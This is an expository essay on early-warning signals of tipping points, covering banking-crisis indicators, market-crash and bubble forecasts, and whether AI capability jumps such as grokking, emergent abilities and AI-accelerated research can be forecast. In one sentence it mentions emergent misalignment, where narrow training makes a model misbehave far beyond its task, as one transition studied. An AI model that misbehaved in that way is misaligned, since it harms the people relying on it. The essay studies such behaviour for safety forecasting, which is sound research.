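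These ratios compare rates, and quiet periods are far more common than crises, so a ratio of 20 per cent does not mean one false call for every five correct ones, as Aldasoro and colleagues describe it. Their own rule of thumb is that a crisis follows about half of the warnings. The crises also aren't all independent tests, since 12 of the 19 in the smaller sample used to compare indicators were part of the global crisis of 2008.

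Basel III, the international banking rules that regulators agreed after 2008, uses the credit gap as a guide for setting the countercyclical buffer. This buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. Under the guide, the buffer starts at a gap of 2 percentage points and rises steadily to 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Regulators can depart from this guide. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) found in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* that the gap worked better than the other variables they compared.

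Critics of the credit-to-GDP gap have concentrated on its trend. Using data from 43 countries, Quast finds that each new quarter changes the trend estimated for earlier quarters, so regulators may set the capital buffer too high or too low, or move it in the wrong direction. Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, show that the gap is almost the same as the change in the debt ratio over the past 16 quarters, which is much simpler to calculate and explain. A long boom also raises the trend for years afterwards. In June 2017 Spain's gap was still about −51 points, so its debt ratio would have had to rise by 60 points relative to the trend to trigger a warning. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that many of the criticisms have merit but argue that others rest on a misunderstanding of what the buffer is for.

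### When debt and prices rise together

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It counts a country as overheating if its debt growth over the previous three years is in the top fifth of the sample and its asset-price growth is in the top third. It applies this rule separately to business debt with share prices and to household debt with house prices.

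A crisis began in about 4 per cent of years overall. The chance of a crisis within three years was 45 per cent after business overheating, 37 per cent after household overheating and roughly 7 per cent in normal times. Debt growth alone was a much weaker predictor. The next table shows how the results change with the warning rule.

| Warning | Crises with a warning in the previous three years | Warnings followed by a crisis within three years | Non-crisis years with a warning in the previous three years |
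|---|---|---|---|
| Business overheating | 40% | 45% | 11% |
| Household overheating | 48% | 37% | 16% |
| Either | 64% | 36% | 21% |
| Both | 16% | 79% | 3% |
| Either, with lower thresholds | 82% | 20% | 59% |

Warnings were most often correct when both sectors overheated, but this happened before only 7 of 44 crises. With the lower thresholds, regulators would have had a warning before most crises, but warnings would also have been in effect much of the time.

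The count of false alarms depends on the three-year limit. By the household measure, the United States was overheating every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because they came more than three years before the crisis, even though the same boom ended in it. Still, a regulator in 2002 could not have known that the crisis was five years away.

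Greenwood and colleagues chose their thresholds using the whole record, including years that a forecaster would not yet have seen. They got similar results when they based the thresholds only on past data and when they ended the analysis before 2008. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on hindsight, though the researchers still knew from earlier work that credit booms often precede crises.

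They also found that overheating abroad raises a country's risk of a crisis. In 2007, Germany was nowhere near overheating, but about a third of the countries in the sample were overheating. Accounting for those countries raised Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years to 37 per cent, and a crisis began there in 2008. This may help explain why Rose and Spiegel found so little, since booms in several countries can make a crisis likely, while financial links help determine which other countries suffer.

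### Does machine learning help?

Machine-learning models can find combinations of conditions that a simple threshold would miss, but there are few crises to train them on. Ristolainen (2017), in *Predicting Banking Crises with Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on earlier crises and found that it could predict every banking crisis in the test set 24 months ahead. This hit rate is weak evidence of the model's accuracy without a count of false alarms.

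Studies comparing machine learning with simpler models have given conflicting results. In 2019 Johannes Beutel and co-workers compared several machine-learning methods with logistic regression, a standard statistical model, using only data from before each forecast. Logistic regression predicted better, although the other methods fitted the earlier data more closely. In 2020 Kristina Bluwstein and co-workers at the Bank of England found that machine learning did better on records from 17 countries going back to 1870. They relied largely on cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing and trains the model on the rest. The training data can then include crises later than the one being predicted. Beutel's comparison is closer to real use because forecasters have only past data.

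### Slowing down in market prices

A market crash could plausibly be a critical transition, because falling prices force indebted investors to sell, which lowers prices further. But critical slowing down is hard to detect in prices. Traders who knew that a price would return slowly to its usual level could profit from the delay, and their trades would speed up the return. Prices also drift without a clear equilibrium, so their measured autocorrelation depends heavily on how the analyst removes the trend.

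In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined American, German and British share indices before major crashes. Variance rose strongly, but they found no critical slowing down. They concluded that growing noise had probably tipped the markets, which would explain why only variance rose. They also warned that rising variance could give false alarms.

Cees Diks and co-workers found more support for the theory. In the final version of their study, published in 2019, they found evidence of slowing before the crash of October 1987, but weaker and more mixed results for later crises.

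*How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* (Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong, 2018) lists earlier research, including both of these projects. Six of the listed studies looked for rising variance and rising autocorrelation in financial or housing markets. All six found rising variance, and four found rising autocorrelation. Two of those four studied the same market, American housing.

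Wen and colleagues suspected some researchers had missed early-warning signals because their data were too sparse. They analysed exchange rates between the Australian dollar and the yen from 1995 to early 2010, and between the Swiss franc and the yen in 2008 and 2009. They looked for periods when autocorrelation, variance and the strength of slow fluctuations all rose together and ended at high levels.

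The method worked best with one price every 15 or 30 seconds. Signals appeared up to three days before the largest fall in the Australian dollar, on 6 October 2008. When Wen and colleagues thinned the data, the signals generally became unreliable at intervals longer than about two minutes, though some persisted at intervals of up to five minutes. However, they judged the sparse data by whether it reproduced the signals in the dense data, so the comparison does not show whether sparse data would fail to warn of a crash.

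They also found that large price movements were between 1.7 and 12 times as likely when there had been a signal within the previous day. In most of their tests, more than 10 per cent of the periods with a recent signal had a large movement, compared with at most 5 per cent of the others.

Variance gave the best result, but that result has a simpler explanation. Turbulent days in financial markets tend to follow other turbulent days, so high variance would predict large movements even if no threshold existed. The significance test was also rather easy to pass, because Wen and colleagues compared the data with shuffled versions. They chose their settings using the same data, so data from a new period would provide a better test.

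### Forecasting the end of a bubble

The physicist Didier Sornette looks for a different pattern. In Sornette's model, investors imitate one another, so prices rise faster and faster, with oscillations that become more rapid as the bubble nears its end. The logarithm of the price at time t follows

A + B(c − t)^m + C(c − t)^m cos[ω ln(c − t) − φ],

where c is the most likely time for the bubble to end. The other six letters are constants to estimate from the data. A formula with seven adjustable constants can fit many price records closely, so forecasts made in advance are much stronger evidence than fits to past crashes.

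Sornette's forecasts have included successes and failures. On 10 July 2009 he and his colleagues predicted that a bubble in Chinese shares would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and fell by more than 20 per cent within a month. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou used a related model to forecast that American shares would fall severely from early 2003 into 2004. The S&P 500 rose by 26 per cent in 2003.

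In November 2009 Sornette's group began a better test. They published a digital fingerprint of each forecast document and released the documents themselves six months later, so anyone could check that the forecasts had not changed. The first round had only four forecasts, too few to estimate how often the method is right. In this model a bubble can end in slower growth instead of a crash, which makes a forecast easier to fulfil and less useful to an investor.

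### Warnings that change what they predict

Sealing the documents also kept the forecasts from influencing the market. Unlike a geological fault, governments, banks and investors can react to a public warning. Berg and Pattillo point out that authorities or lenders may respond to a warning and prevent the crisis, so a system that works at first may stop working once researchers publish it.

Suppose 100 countries receive a warning, and 40 of them would have a crisis if nobody acted. If governments prevent half of these crises, only 20 happen, and the number of apparent false alarms rises from 60 to 80. If they prevent all 40, the record looks the same as if none of the 100 countries had ever been in danger.

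A warning can also cause a crisis if investors sell a currency because a well-known indicator suggests it is weak. The warning would then count as a success, even if the currency would have survived without it.

Recent warnings are hard to score. In June 2017 the credit gap was above its warning threshold in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Switzerland. None had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years, so all four warnings count as false alarms. But Hong Kong and Switzerland had required their banks to hold extra capital, and nobody knows whether they would have had a crisis without it. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse did need a rescue in 2023, but this was well outside the three-year limit and had much to do with the bank's own losses and scandals.

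In the lake experiment that tested acting on a warning, the researchers kept fertilising a second lake to see what would happen without intervention. A government that acts on a warning has no second economy for comparison. Researchers could compare countries just above a warning threshold with others just below it, but crises are so rare that this might require decades of data.

The same problem makes it hard to judge what a false alarm costs. Greenwood and colleagues argue that governments should respond to at least some warnings unless false alarms are extremely expensive compared with missed crises. They take the fairly normal economic growth after past false alarms as a hint that the costs may be small. However, governments did not have this warning system for most of the period, so normal growth after a false alarm doesn't show what raising interest rates or restricting lending in response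 would have cost.

Some regulators now rely less on warnings by requiring banks to hold a capital buffer even when risks look ordinary. The Bank of England, for example, aims for a buffer of 2 per cent in normal conditions. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) report that many countries released their buffers during the Covid-19 crisis, the first time regulators had widely used them in a downturn. The extra capital could absorb losses whatever their cause, including those from a pandemic that no measure of debt could have predicted.

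## Do AI capability thresholds have the structure the theory requires?

Most AI capability thresholds lack the structure the theory requires. An abrupt gain in ability while a single network is training comes closest, although it is unclear whether such a network is ever near an equilibrium. A jump in ability between a model and its larger successor involves two separate systems rather than a change in one, and a danger threshold in a safety policy need not mark any change in how AI develops. AI that speeds up AI research may have a real threshold, but progress would probably pass it too quickly for anyone to measure critical slowing down.

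Critical slowing down requires a state that recovers from small disturbances, a control parameter that changes much more slowly than the state recovers, and a recovery rate that falls to zero at the threshold. Detecting it also requires steady noise and frequent measurements. The table compares these conditions with four meanings of "threshold" in AI. Its entries are inferences from the theory, not experimental findings.

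| Condition | Abrupt gain in one training run | Jump between models | Line in a safety policy | AI speeding up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that recovers | For some quantities, mostly late in training | No single state | Not needed | Perhaps the pace of progress |
| A slow driver | Unclear | Model size, in large steps | Ability may rise slowly | Probably too fast |
| Recovery rate falls to zero | In some transitions | Nothing to track | No reason to expect it | Depends how research works |
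| Steady noise | Changes with training settings | Data and methods also change | Depends on the test | Unlikely |
| Dense measurement | Yes | A few models | Possible | Probably too sparse |

### An abrupt gain during training

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Some abilities appear abruptly during training. In grokking, for example, a network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones for a long time, then quickly learns to solve the new ones too. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics changed abruptly at about the same point in training, with no sign of these changes in the ordinary loss curve.

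*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) tracks how a network's losses on different examples fluctuate together over a sliding window. It proves that one of its statistics gives early warning of continuous transitions through critical slowing down. Discontinuous transitions, like the freezing of water, can occur without this warning, so a developer would need to know which kind to expect. Losses on related examples might also start to move together when a network learns a skill gradually, without crossing a threshold.

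There is some evidence that grokking is continuous. Ping Wang's *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measured how far disturbances spread through the signals that adjust a network's parameters, and how this spread grows with network size. The exponent for this growth rose gradually from about 0.90 before the abrupt improvement to 1.20 after it. But the networks had at most 2,001 parameters and learned a task with only four examples. The exponent also comes from comparing networks of eight sizes, and it isn't a recovery rate.

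### Is a network in training near an equilibrium?

The theory assumes a system that stays at equilibrium unless disturbed, whereas training is meant to keep changing the network. A long plateau in performance may look like an equilibrium while the network is still changing. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which internal measures of progress improved smoothly before the visible jump in performance.

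A network can also stay for a long time near a saddle, a point that is stable in most directions but unstable in at least one. If a useful pattern in the parameters starts at a millionth of its full strength and grows by 1 per cent per step, it takes about 1,400 steps to reach full strength and spends two-thirds of that time below 1 per cent of full strength. An observer would see a plateau and then a sudden gain, although the landscape hadn't changed and no recovery rate had fallen.

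Experiments suggest that networks behave more like the theory's systems late in training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a test in which two copies of a partly trained network continue training with different random influences, such as the order of the data. Copies made early end up in different valleys of the loss landscape, while copies made late stay in the same one. Temporarily corrupting the training data can also do permanent damage early in training, but the effects are reversible later. If an ability appears early, the network may therefore not have been in a stable state beforehand.

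Truong and colleagues looked for a control parameter in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. They focused on the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the parameters. It rises while a network memorises its examples and then falls, because the training method penalises large parameters. For a given task and penalty, grokking occurred when the norm reached the same value each time, to within 1 to 2 per cent, which looks very much like a bifurcation.

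Two interventions point to a different explanation. When the researchers changed the norm once and then continued training, the norm recovered and the time of grokking moved by only about 15 per cent. When they held the norm at a fixed level, the networks still grokked, but they took exponentially longer at higher levels. By the fitted formula, a norm 10 per cent higher roughly doubles the delay. The norm therefore sets the speed of grokking in these networks, but they can grok without reaching a particular norm. A lake held short of its fold, by contrast, would stay clear indefinitely unless a chance disturbance tipped it. These networks trained on all their examples at every step, so there was no sampling noise to cause a chance jump, although the exponential delay resembles the wait for one.

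Large networks usually train on random batches of data, which supply noise. However, developers often lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, as training proceeds. In a simple one-dimensional valley, halving the learning rate can raise the autocorrelation between steps from 0.8 to 0.9 and cut the variance by about half without any change in the valley's shape. An analyst who ignored the training schedule could mistake the higher autocorrelation for a sign of an approaching transition, much as a new satellite sensor can make a forest appear to have changed.

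### A jump between models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and described the change as a phase transition. On one arithmetic test, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters and far above chance from that size up.

Each point on such a graph is a separate model. A small model doesn't turn into a large one, so no one can follow a single state's recovery as size increases. In principle, a set of networks that differ only in size could replace a single changing one, as many patches of grassland can replace a long record of one patch. But successive models usually differ in their data and training methods as well as their size, and a model family may have only a handful of members.

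Researchers also disagree about whether the jumps are real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that they mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, the units of text that a model produces, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a completely correct answer is p¹⁰:

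| Chance of each token being right | Chance of the whole answer being right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden gain. The first of these models would usually score zero on a test with 200 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with size, though they had only four model sizes to compare.

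*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) objects that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to judge arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model gives 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The paper also points to tasks, including translation from French, where performance jumped even when answers received partial credit.

Other work has found abrupt changes without all-or-nothing scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of exam questions began to improve only once a model's training loss fell below a certain level. This was also true when the researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and co-workers in which models learned almost nothing from a small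 collection of facts until it made up a large enough share of the training data. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a simpler reason for some jumps, which is that a model with too few layers cannot solve certain retrieval tasks at all.

In the largest comparison that Berti and colleagues discuss, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on another six, and found that performance changed gradually on all twelve. Pooling the models could blur thresholds that fall at different model sizes in different families, so this result doesn't rule out a jump within one family. The scoring method probably explains many of the reported jumps, but not all.

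### When chance decides which models succeed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 small networks of each size to add long numbers, varying only the random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its data. They then tested the networks on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that mostly succeeded and one of networks that mostly failed.

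As size increased, the share of successful networks generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one network of each size might see a sudden gain or a smooth one, depending on luck. The results still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method didn't create the clusters.

They found similar clusters among versions of a language model with half a billion parameters. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they made 80 versions of an existing model by replacing part of it with random values, then trained each one further. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the new data, some versions scored near zero because they couldn't follow the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25 per cent (the score expected from guessing) or more. This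 is indirect evidence about full training runs, because all 80 versions shared most of their training.

If large models behave in the same way, the spread of results across seeds could give some warning. For example, if failures score 0 and successes score 1, the variance across runs is about 0.01 when 1 per cent succeed and 0.25 when half do. This rise in variance is closer to flickering than to slowing down, because it shows that a second outcome exists but doesn't show a change in recovery. Detecting it early would also be very expensive, because at a success rate of 1 per cent a developer would need 69 runs for an even chance of seeing at least one success.

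Even counting successful runs gives no warning when networks are too small for any run to succeed. In the addition task, the successful cluster appeared suddenly when networks reached three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity needed to learn the skill.

### A line in a safety policy

A capability threshold in a safety policy is a level of ability at which a developer or government judges that new risks or duties begin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a score rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size, and an ability counts as present once the score passes a fixed cut-off. Changing the cut-off changes when the model passes it but not how the model learns.

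The danger can still change abruptly at a capability threshold. A river may rise smoothly until it overflows a flood wall, which puts the town behind the wall in much greater danger. But the river doesn't recover more slowly from each rainstorm as it nears the top of the wall. Measuring the water level and forecasting its rise would be far more useful than calculating its autocorrelation, and the same is true of a model's score.

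Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposes a threshold of this kind. It treats AI as very dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year in that period, it would halve every four months at the threshold. The multiple of three is a judgement about danger, not a claim that research behaves differently on either side of it.

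The proposed warning is an earlier point on the same curve. If a company makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months, and AI is plausibly the cause, it should pause development unless it has strong protections. Measuring over 18 months averages out lucky streaks but delays the warning. If the pace of progress doubled every year, the 18-month average wouldn't reach twice the old pace until the current pace was about 3.2 times the old one, which is past the danger line. If the pace doubled every two years, the warning would come about five months before the pace reached that line.

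Forethought allows a six-month average when AI is very likely to be the cause. In the faster case, this would give about four months' notice, minus any measurement delay. The note recommends measuring progress every two months and testing whether AI can do research tasks by itself, in case progress speeds up too suddenly for the first warning to work.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Better AI can help researchers build still better AI. Suppose each advance leads to r further advances of the same size about six months later, while people working without AI keep adding new ones. This model has the same mathematics as an epidemic model, with r as the reproduction number and a threshold at r = 1. The recovery time is six months divided by (1 − r).

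However, an infected person usually stops spreading the disease after a while, whereas a better algorithm keeps on being useful. A common kind of economic growth model treats improvements as lasting but assumes that new ones become harder to find. Let g be the growth rate of AI software and n the growth rate of other research inputs, such as staff and computing hardware. Let b measure how quickly advances become harder to find and s how much better software speeds up research. Then

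dg/dt = g[n − (b − s)g].

The feedback strength is r = s/b. When r is below 1, the growth rate settles at n/(b − s), which rises without limit as r approaches 1. The slope at that equilibrium is −n, so the recovery rate is n for any such r. Progress therefore gets faster as the feedback strengthens, but without critical slowing down.

The next table compares the two models, assuming that other inputs grow by 20 per cent a year in the second. It illustrates what the analogy implies and is not an estimate of real feedback.

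| Feedback strength r | Settled pace, relative to no feedback | Recovery time, epidemic model | Recovery time, growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 year | 5 years |
| 0.67 | 3 | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 years | 5 years |

The two models differ on slowing down but give the same average pace, so the pace is safer to watch. In both, a company would reach twice and then three times its old pace well before the feedback strength passed 1, provided the feedback grew slowly enough for the pace to settle.

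An early-warning signal probably wouldn't be detectable in time. Collecting 50 measurements at two-month intervals would take more than eight years. If the feedback strength rose from 0.5 to the threshold of 1 in two years, the pace of AI progress would still be adjusting when the threshold was passed, much as European case numbers were still falling from the first COVID-19 wave when the reproduction number began to climb. New chips, hiring and changes in investment would also disturb the measurements.

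As with an epidemic, it may be better to estimate the feedback strength directly. This would require estimating how much AI speeds up research, how much better AI becomes as a result, and how quickly new advances become harder to find. The randomised trials and staff surveys that Forethought recommends could help with the first. The other two are harder to estimate because a company can't rerun several years of research under different conditions.

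### The case for and against the analogy

The best case for borrowing the theory comes from training runs. Researchers can record a small network at every step, restart it from an identical state, disturb it on purpose and train others that never go through the transition. Few ecologists have so much control over what they study. Researchers have begun to use these advantages. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), for example, compared six runs that grokked with six controls. Some simple learning problems also have a real fold. Truong and colleagues identify one in a linear model that shows double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again around the point where a model can fit all its training data.

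The main difficulty is that a large model learns many things at once. If the examples that depend on a particular skill account for 1 per cent of the variance in the measured loss, a fivefold rise in their variance would raise the total by only 4 per cent. Measuring those examples separately would solve this problem, but the developer would need to know which examples to measure.

Choosing examples to test for an ability is easy in some cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence. If "A B C" appears in a text and "A B" comes up again later, they make the model more likely to predict "C" next. Repeated sequences are therefore an obvious test of this skill. Choosing examples is much harder for an ability that nobody has foreseen, which is where a general warning signal would be most valuable.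 A dangerous ability could also develop gradually, with no transition for the signal to precede.

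## Which advance signals of new AI capabilities have been tested?

Researchers have forecast abrupt gains in ability most convincingly in small networks, where they know which internal parts a skill needs and can watch those parts form. Signals that don't require this knowledge often change before a gain, but few studies have checked how often they change when no gain follows. Developers of the largest models mostly rely on test scores and trends, which have shown that abilities were growing but have been off by about a year on the timing.

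Most of the experiments use either grokking or the formation of induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated sequence. Researchers can reproduce both abrupt gains at will.

### Signals that need no knowledge of the skill

Hennick and Corlouer's signal, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. Their matrix describes how the network's losses on a set of examples vary together. Suppose the losses on ten examples each have a variance of 1. If they fluctuate independently, all ten eigenvalues are 1 and the heat capacity is 0. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 5.5, the other nine are 0.5, and the heat capacity is 2.25. A new skill affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples may start to move together before the average loss falls.

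In Hennick and Corlouer's tests, the signal appeared before transitions in simple linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave well beyond that task. They already knew how to produce these transitions. Howe (2026) points out in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler signals.

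*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* instead measures how much the order of two training steps, each fitting a different batch of examples, affects the network's resulting weights. Reversing the steps would make no difference on a uniform slope, but it usually does on a curved loss landscape. The study divides the distance between the two resulting sets of weights by the product of the two step lengths. The result counts as a warning when it exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum.

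On a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 of 13 networks grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of those 12 and never went off in the other. On a second task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, it went off before grokking in all 15 grokking runs that the study lists.

The alarm gave little idea of when grokking would happen. On the bracket task, it went off at step 1,000 in three networks, which grokked at steps 1,200, 10,800 and 44,000. The study reports that lead time grows slightly faster than the total time to grokking (as its 1.18th power on the command task) and suggests using this relationship for prediction. But an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 in those 11 runs would give a power of about 1.21, so the relationship doesn't show that the signal tracks the approach of grokking.

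The evidence on false alarms is also weak. The study reports no false positives among six control networks, but this means only that none of them grokked. The signal may still have risen in them. In the same researcher's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the measure rose 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked. That is well above the tenfold rise required for an alarm, though the measure may not have reached the fixed minimum that is also required.

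Interventions give better evidence that the measure is related to grokking. Mild disturbances that increased it made networks grok about a third sooner on the command task and 40 per cent sooner on the bracket task. Removing or penalising part of each training update suppressed the measure and delayed or prevented grokking, but these changes could slow learning for other reasons.

Two other studies included networks that failed to grok. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured synergy, the information that groups of neurons carry jointly but not separately. Synergy peaked early in networks that later grokked and was lower in those that did not. But the networks that failed had different training settings, so the difference in synergy may have reflected those settings rather than approaching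 grokking. Clauw and colleagues call for more models and statistical tests.

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, applied a model of earthquakes to gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each parameter. In the model, large values spill over onto their neighbours in a cascade. The way cascades grew with network size already differed 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before grokking between networks that grokked and networks that did not. However, the sharp change that Wang treats as the mark of the transition is visible only after lining up the runs by the moment each one grokked, which someone watching a network in training would not know.

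### A forecast from half a circuit

The most thorough test uses a signal specific to one skill, continuing a repeated sequence such as "A B C". A language model can do this in two stages. First, a previous-token head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token, so "C" carries the information that it follows "B". Then, when the model reaches the second "B", an induction head in a later layer matches it to that record and raises the probability of "C". The second stage depends on the first, so the formation of a previous-token head is a plausible precursor of the skill.

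Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The networks had two layers each and differed only in their random seeds. They acquired the skill between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. A warning went off when a network's previous-token head reached a fixed strength, and the warnings came in almost the same order as the networks acquired the skill (rank correlation 0.977). The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training needed to acquire the skill.

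A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation, even though Howe chose the best loss level with hindsight, but its median lead was only 50 steps. This means it detected the gain as it was happening. A high correlation is therefore little evidence of early warning unless the researcher also reports the lead time.

Howe used half the networks to turn the warning into a forecast interval 300 steps wide. In each of the other 15, the skill appeared within its forecast interval. Without the warning, someone who had trained several such networks could have guessed that the next one would acquire the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the warning narrowed the window from about 1,750 steps to 300.

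To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not acquire the skill. Ten saw the language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head to work. None of them set off the warning. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it under new conditions:

| Change from the original networks | Skill appeared within the forecast interval | False alarms in blocked networks |
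|---|---|---|
| Wider network, fewer repeated passages | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate (revised rule) | 5 of 5 | None |

The last test needed a revised rule because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the number of steps between the warning and the skill's appearance. The warning's relative timing was more stable, typically 84 per cent of the way to the skill's appearance. The revised rule therefore multiplies the step at which the warning occurs by 1.11 and 1.36 to give a forecast interval. For a warning at step 5,000, the interval would be steps 5,550 to 6,800, so the revised rule is more general but considerably less precise.

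### Attempts to fool the forecast

Howe also designed a language to make the warning fail. In this language, knowing the previous token helps a network predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so previous-token heads form whether or not induction is possible. The warning gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn induction.

Adding a second condition, that the network is also starting to predict repeated sequences better, solved the problem. The combined warning gave no false alarms in the ten blocked networks. In the ten networks that could acquire the skill, it went off a median of 1,900 steps before the skill appeared, and it ranked them perfectly. With only ten blocked networks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Across all 33 blocked networks in the experiments, the corresponding limit is about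 9 per cent.

Generic signals did badly when tested in a similar way. In an earlier part of the project, with 466 grokking runs, a spectral probe that required no knowledge of the task seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. Howe then preregistered a test of it on new data. The probe gave false alarms in networks that could not grok, and it turned out to have been mostly detecting Howe's changes to the training. Hennick and Corlouer's measure is different, so this failure doesn't refute it, but it has yet to pass a test of this kind.

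Another forecaster combined several measurements and gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on ordinary runs. It failed when Howe altered the training so that the weight norm, the overall size of the parameters, no longer tracked learning. The change disrupted the features that had kept the forecaster's false alarms low. Developers often change how they train large models, so a warning system tuned on one model could fail on the next without anyone noticing.

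Public language models give some support for the induction precursor outside artificial languages. In three model families, the previous-token head formed before the skill. In one of them, the model had the head but not the skill after 1 billion tokens of training, and had both by the next saved copy, at 21 billion tokens. That gap is too wide to test a forecast of when the skill will appear. All five models from another family acquired the skill at about the same point, so they could not be used to test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

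One independent researcher did the whole study with a single graphics card. It forecasts one skill, whose mechanism was already known, mostly in tiny models. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository, but no outside organisation scored them, whereas one does in prospective tests of earthquake forecasts. A developer training one very large model has no set of identical copies for calibrating the forecast and usually no blocked versions for counting false alarms. For most abilities that worry safety researchers, nobody knows which circuit to watch.

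The induction precursor also has little to do with critical slowing down. It is a component that the skill needs, so it would be informative even if the network's recovery from disturbances never changed.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

Methods for the largest models don't look for slower recovery either. They measure an ability and project it forwards.

Successive models may all score zero on a test even while their chance of success is rising. In 2024 Shengding Hu and co-workers proposed letting models attempt each task very many times, so that even rare successes become measurable. Suppose three successively larger models succeed once in 100,000, once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 attempts. All three would probably score zero on a 200-question test, but if the trend continued, the next model would succeed about once in 100 attempts.

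Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong suggested another approach the same year. They train smaller models further on the task itself (fine-tuning), which can bring out a skill the models would otherwise be too weak to show. They measure how the point at which the skill appears shifts with the amount of fine-tuning, and use this to estimate how capable a model must be to show the skill without fine-tuning.

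Both methods can give warning before anyone trains the larger model, which a signal measured during training can't do. But they work only for skills that someone has already thought of and can test, and they depend on the pattern in small models continuing in larger ones. If the random seed determines which large models succeed, as it did in the experiments on adding long numbers, even a good forecast of the average could be wrong about the one model a developer trains.

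### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The best-known trend at the frontier is the growth in time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months.

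Starting from one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about seven hours in November 2026 and 27 hours in December 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The old trend correctly predicted that horizons would grow, but its date for 27 hours was about 13 months too late. This comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime.

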